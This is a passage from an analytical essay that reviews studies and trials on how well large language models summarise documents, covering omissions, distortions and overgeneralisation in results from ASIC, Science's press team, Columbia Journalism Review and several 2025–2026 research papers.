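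Periapt Games uses the same idea to list kinds of texts that LLMs should handle especially badly, including texts that contradict common wisdom, texts that deliberately leave out something their genre normally contains, and texts that use a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense. The list isn't based on tests, but it makes Wierda's account easier to check because one can pick such texts before seeing any summaries. The pension paper would be a natural candidate because it expresses distrust of compliance.

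Chisnall's rule differs from Voss's. He expects LLMs to do well when the conversion they have to make follows patterns that were common in training. His example is comments on computer code, since programmers often reuse similar structures and names. He argues that summarising doesn't have such a regular pattern. If he is right, the number of words going in and coming out is a poor guide to whether an LLM will succeed.

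Part of the disagreement is about what "summary" means. Bailem quotes Merriam-Webster, which defines the noun as an abstract, abridgment or compendium, and the adjective as "covering the main points succinctly". An abridgment may be just a shortened text, so by the noun's definition ChatGPT did summarise the pension paper and Wierda's title is wrong. It still failed by the adjective's definition, and one can say so without any theory of what LLMs understand.

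## What have later studies found about machine summaries?

Wierda's tests found three kinds of failure, which the post treats as one. ChatGPT omitted the Council of Stakeholders, and Gemini added unsupported statements about a post it hadn't read. The reversed view of regulation is better described as a distortion, because the pension paper does discuss regulation but the summary misstated its position. A model can avoid one kind of failure and still produce another, and most later studies measure only one or two of the three.

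An Australian trial that made the news in September 2024 mixed all three. Crikey's headline, quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, called AI "worse than humans in every way" at summarising. According to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024), Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, hired Amazon Web Services to test Meta's Llama2-70B on public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Five ASIC employees scored the model's summaries and human ones without knowing that an AI had written any of them. The human summaries got 61 points out of 75 and the model's got 35.

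The assessors complained of missed key points, incorrect information and "strange choices about what to highlight", but a single total can't show how much each fault lowered the model's score. ASIC's chair told senators that the summaries were bland but not misleading, while Amazon's draft report said that some did mislead. Three of the five assessors said afterwards that they had suspected an AI trial, so the blinding was imperfect.

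According to interest.co.nz, the trial ran from 15 January to 16 February 2024. It ended three months before Wierda's post, although the results came out later. The testers had one week to tune the model and its instructions, and better models appeared during their work. The model they tested, Llama 2, is long obsolete, and its scores are now mostly of historical interest.

### Conclusions broader than the source

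*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is a much larger study of distortion. It covers 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Two coders marked a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things instead of those studied, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into advice. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from and mostly agreed with the first two.

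One of the abstracts reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none. Llama 3.3 70B called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary has the subject and the direction of the result right, but it omits the doses and the 26 weeks.

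Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked only for a summary of each, ChatGPT-4o drew a broad conclusion in 65, DeepSeek in 46 and Llama 3.3 70B in 89. When the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the counts rose to 80, 87 and 93. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may encourage it, but they did not test this.

They recommend Claude, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote broad conclusions in 40 cases, only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, which is on their list of models that overgeneralise. The two models' p-values were 0.064 and 0.047 respectively, so neither would be on the list under the stricter threshold that the paper sets for this analysis (p below 0.025).

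Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries by medical experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts'. Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it, so the models did not necessarily write nearly five times as many broad conclusions. For example, ChatGPT-4o's 65 cases are 3.25 times the abstracts' 20, but the odds ratio is (65/35)/(20/80), or about 7.4.

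Utrecht University's own publicity has a similar problem. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but Peters and Chin-Yee counted conclusions broader than the source, and they point out that broad statements are not always wrong.

Shortening, as Wierda describes it, would produce some of this distortion, because leaving out a dose or a time limit makes a summary shorter. Changing "was" to "is" doesn't, so the models did more than shorten the text. The study doesn't show how often they leave out a main point, because a summary that omitted the chief finding could still count as suitably cautious. Developers have since replaced all ten models, but that alone is no reason to expect an improvement, because most of the newer models in the study overgeneralised more than the older ones.

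The press team at *Science* found a cruder distortion when it tested ChatGPT Plus. A study had found a correlation between higher childhood body mass index and schizophrenia, but ChatGPT offered the title "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". In *Can ChatGPT help science writers*, Eisenstadt (2025) concludes that ChatGPT did not meet the team's standards for its briefs to reporters.

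Over about a year, the team ran about 64 papers through ChatGPT with three prompts that it hardly changed. The writer of each paper's human brief then rated ChatGPT's versions from 1 to 5 on how compelling they were and whether they would fit among the team's own briefs. Eisenstadt says in Grammar Girl's *What a ‘Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI* that the averages all fell between 2 and 3. The team tested no reasoning models, and the versions of ChatGPT it used are out of date.

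These judges knew which summary was ChatGPT's and were comparing it with their own work, which is a serious weakness. Eisenstadt defends the choice in *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* (The Last Word on Nothing). If a summary doesn't mention that a study was done in mice, only someone who has read the study will notice. An independent judge would have been fairer to ChatGPT but worse at finding omissions, unless the judge read every paper first.

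Eisenstadt says that ChatGPT could "transcribe" research but not "translate" it. This resembles Wierda's distinction between shortening and summarising, but translating also includes explaining how a study fits into its field. The paper itself may not explain that, so a summary could state every essential point of the paper and still fail by this standard. ChatGPT also wrote about only one paper when asked to cover two together, which is closer to Wierda's complaint.

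ChatGPT did well on review articles, and Eisenstadt's explanation is that their authors had already interpreted the research. By that reasoning, the pension paper should have been fairly easy to summarise, because its authors had written a summary chapter.

### Choosing what matters

Omission is the failure that matters most for Wierda's thesis, and the evidence on it is mixed. For *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025), the journalist Hilke Schellmann and a team gave four chatbots the records of local government meetings in three places in the United States, running each of six prompts five times. In summaries of about 200 words, ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Perplexity Pro beat the human writers, with more facts and almost no unsupported additions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

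In summaries of about 500 words, the chatbots included only about half of the facts in the human versions. This is odd if the models struggle to choose what matters, because a shorter summary forces harder choices. But the team counted facts, and a summary can include many facts and still miss the meeting's most important decision. The team also compared the long summaries with a human version, which makes any different selection of facts look like an omission. People needed three to four hours for each long summary and the chatbots about a minute, so a newsroom might accept some omissions for background reading. Schellmann advises against publishing the long chatbot summaries.

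Zeweniuk, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Beyond Paraphrasing*, looked at what kinds of statements go missing. They matched 45 human summaries of news stories and business reviews with their source passages, and sorted the statements into three types. A paraphrase keeps the same information in other words. A generalisation drops detail, as when a source says investigators are trying to piece together what led to some deaths and the summary says "Investigators are working on a case". A conclusion adds something the source only implies, such as that mystery surrounds the deaths. Generalisations and conclusions together made up 25% to 30% of the human summaries, depending on the collection.

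The researchers then had three systems summarise 26 sets of documents, and an expert checked which statements from the human summaries also appeared in the machine ones.

| Type of statement in the human summary | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B | PRIMERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 54% | 56% | 35% |
| Generalisation | 34% | 36% | 17% |
| Conclusion | 31% | 33% | 0% |

The abstract of *Beyond Paraphrasing* says this suggests that models struggle to apply reasoning in summaries, but the limitations section qualifies that claim. Zeweniuk and colleagues couldn't classify the machine summaries directly, so they don't know how many conclusions the summaries contained, only that these rarely matched the human ones. Sometimes a system picked the same information as a human but expressed it at a different level of detail, and this counted as a miss.

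There is also no second human summary to compare with. Two people paraphrasing the same sentence will write nearly the same thing, but they may well draw different conclusions from it, so a second person might also have matched fewer of the first person's conclusions than paraphrases. The three systems were small or old even in 2025, and newer models have replaced them.

The paraphrase row is the relevant one for Wierda's main example, because the pension paper states its proposal outright and ChatGPT didn't have to infer anything to include it. GPT-4o mini missed 46% of the statements that only needed rewording, which suggests that choosing what to include was a problem even where no reasoning was necessary. But some of those misses will again be differences of taste.

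*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tests selection more directly. The researchers had 13 models summarise each document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, on the assumption that a model first drops what it treats as least important. They then listed questions that documents of that type usually answer, such as what treatment a clinical trial tested. If the full answer to a question consists of six claims and a summary supports three, the question scores 0.5. The model gives priority to the questions that still score high in very short summaries.

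The documents were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. The transcripts averaged almost 11,000 words.

On the clinical abstracts, the models kept the study's focus and the patients' condition even in 10-word summaries, while study design and statistical significance mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. The order of priority was almost identical from one run to the next. This counts against Wierda's claim in its literal form, because shortening, as he uses the word, involves no judgement of importance, but these models ranked information consistently and dropped the low-ranked items first.

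But their ranking differed from that of the eighteen experts who rated how important each question was. The researchers compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The figures below are averages over the four types of document.

| Compared with the experts' ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's ratings, when asked directly | 0.53 |
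| Other experts' ratings | 0.37 |
| Priorities in Llama 3.1 70B's summaries | 0.35 |
| Priorities in GPT-4o's summaries | 0.25 |
| Priorities in a baseline of random sentences | 0.22 |

GPT-4o's summaries followed the experts' priorities barely better than randomly picked sentences. Physicians rated the importance of a trial's statistical results 5 out of 5, but the weight given to them in the models' summaries was equivalent to 2.5. Astrophysics experts rated a study's broader context 2.4, partly because they could fill it in themselves, but its weight in the summaries was equivalent to 4.6. This emphasis on background over results is close to Wierda's description of a summary that repeats the build-up and neglects the conclusion.

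The experts often disagreed with one another too. Their agreement was 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for clinical trials, but only 0.26 for computational linguistics and 0.16 for astrophysics. No summary in the last two fields could have satisfied all of them. Their disagreement doesn't fully explain the models' poor results, though, because the models also matched the experts poorly on meetings and trials. The ratings are also a limited standard, because they record what people say is important in a type of document, which may differ from what they would put in a summary of a particular one.

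The most interesting figure is GPT-4o's 0.53. When asked which questions matter, GPT-4o agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other, but its summaries didn't reflect those ratings well. A model can therefore set sensible priorities and not follow them when summarising. A fault in how developers train models to write summaries would explain this at least as well as a complete inability to tell what matters.

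Wierda's volume explanation is about how much space a topic takes up within one document, so a finding about how common topics are across many documents doesn't refute it. The models kept reporting side effects, for example, although only 26% of the clinical abstracts mentioned them. Newer models have since replaced all 13, including GPT-4o, the strongest.

### Does more reasoning help?

If the difficulty is deciding what matters, a model that works through the text before writing might do better. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tested this on 100 documents from each of eight collections, which ranged from chat messages to scientific papers. They gave GPT-4.1 either a plain request or one of eight more elaborate procedures, and compared its summaries with those of the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5.

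People rated some of the summaries out of 5. GPT-5 scored 4.48 for completeness, against 3.82 for GPT-4.1 with a plain request, and 4.42 for faithfulness to the source, against 4.22. The higher completeness score is the best evidence here against Wierda's pessimism about omissions. However, GPT-5 scored only 3.17 for conciseness, against 4.03, and the two systems tied at 4.02 overall. GPT-5 may have left out less mainly because it wrote more. Longer summaries are useful to readers who worry about omissions, but they don't show better judgement of what is essential.

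One procedure resembles listing candidate main points before writing. GPT-4.1 first extracted the most important sentences, then wrote its summary with these added to the document. Completeness fell to 2.77, the lowest score of all. For a guide to cutting vegetables into thin sticks, the extracted sentences left out the final cutting step, and so did the summary. Another procedure, which summarised a document in chunks and then combined the results, applied a length meant for cooked pieces to all pieces.

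Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. When Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, scores on automatic measures of faithfulness fell and similarity to human summaries hardly changed. Their explanation is that a summary requires the model to compress what is already there, rather than derive something new as it would for a mathematics problem. A model that keeps reasoning may fill gaps that the text doesn't have and so add unsupported claims.

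Their results for another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, were less clear. On scientific papers, one measure of factual agreement rose from 0.88 to 0.98 with a small reasoning budget and fell to 0.75 with a larger one, but a different measure was highest with the larger budget. Automatic scores also need some caution, because an LLM acting as judge gave every system between 4.96 and 4.99 for faithfulness, while people gave between 3.98 and 4.42.

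GPT-5 is newer than anything Wierda tried, though OpenAI has since replaced it too. The longest documents in this comparison, the scientific papers, averaged about 6,500 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. That is far shorter than a 50-page policy paper, so GPT-5's good score for completeness may not hold for the kind of text that ChatGPT summarised badly for Wierda.

### Reliable enough for business?

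Wierda also doubted that LLMs would be reliable enough for real business use, but organisations were already trying them. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) describes a 14-week trial with 218 staff that began a week before his post appeared. Businesses have since put LLMs to serious use, especially in writing software, so Wierda was wrong if he meant that they would find no such use. But success with code is weak evidence about summaries, because programmers can run and test code, and a missing function usually makes something fail, while a summary that omits a paper's main proposal produces no error message.
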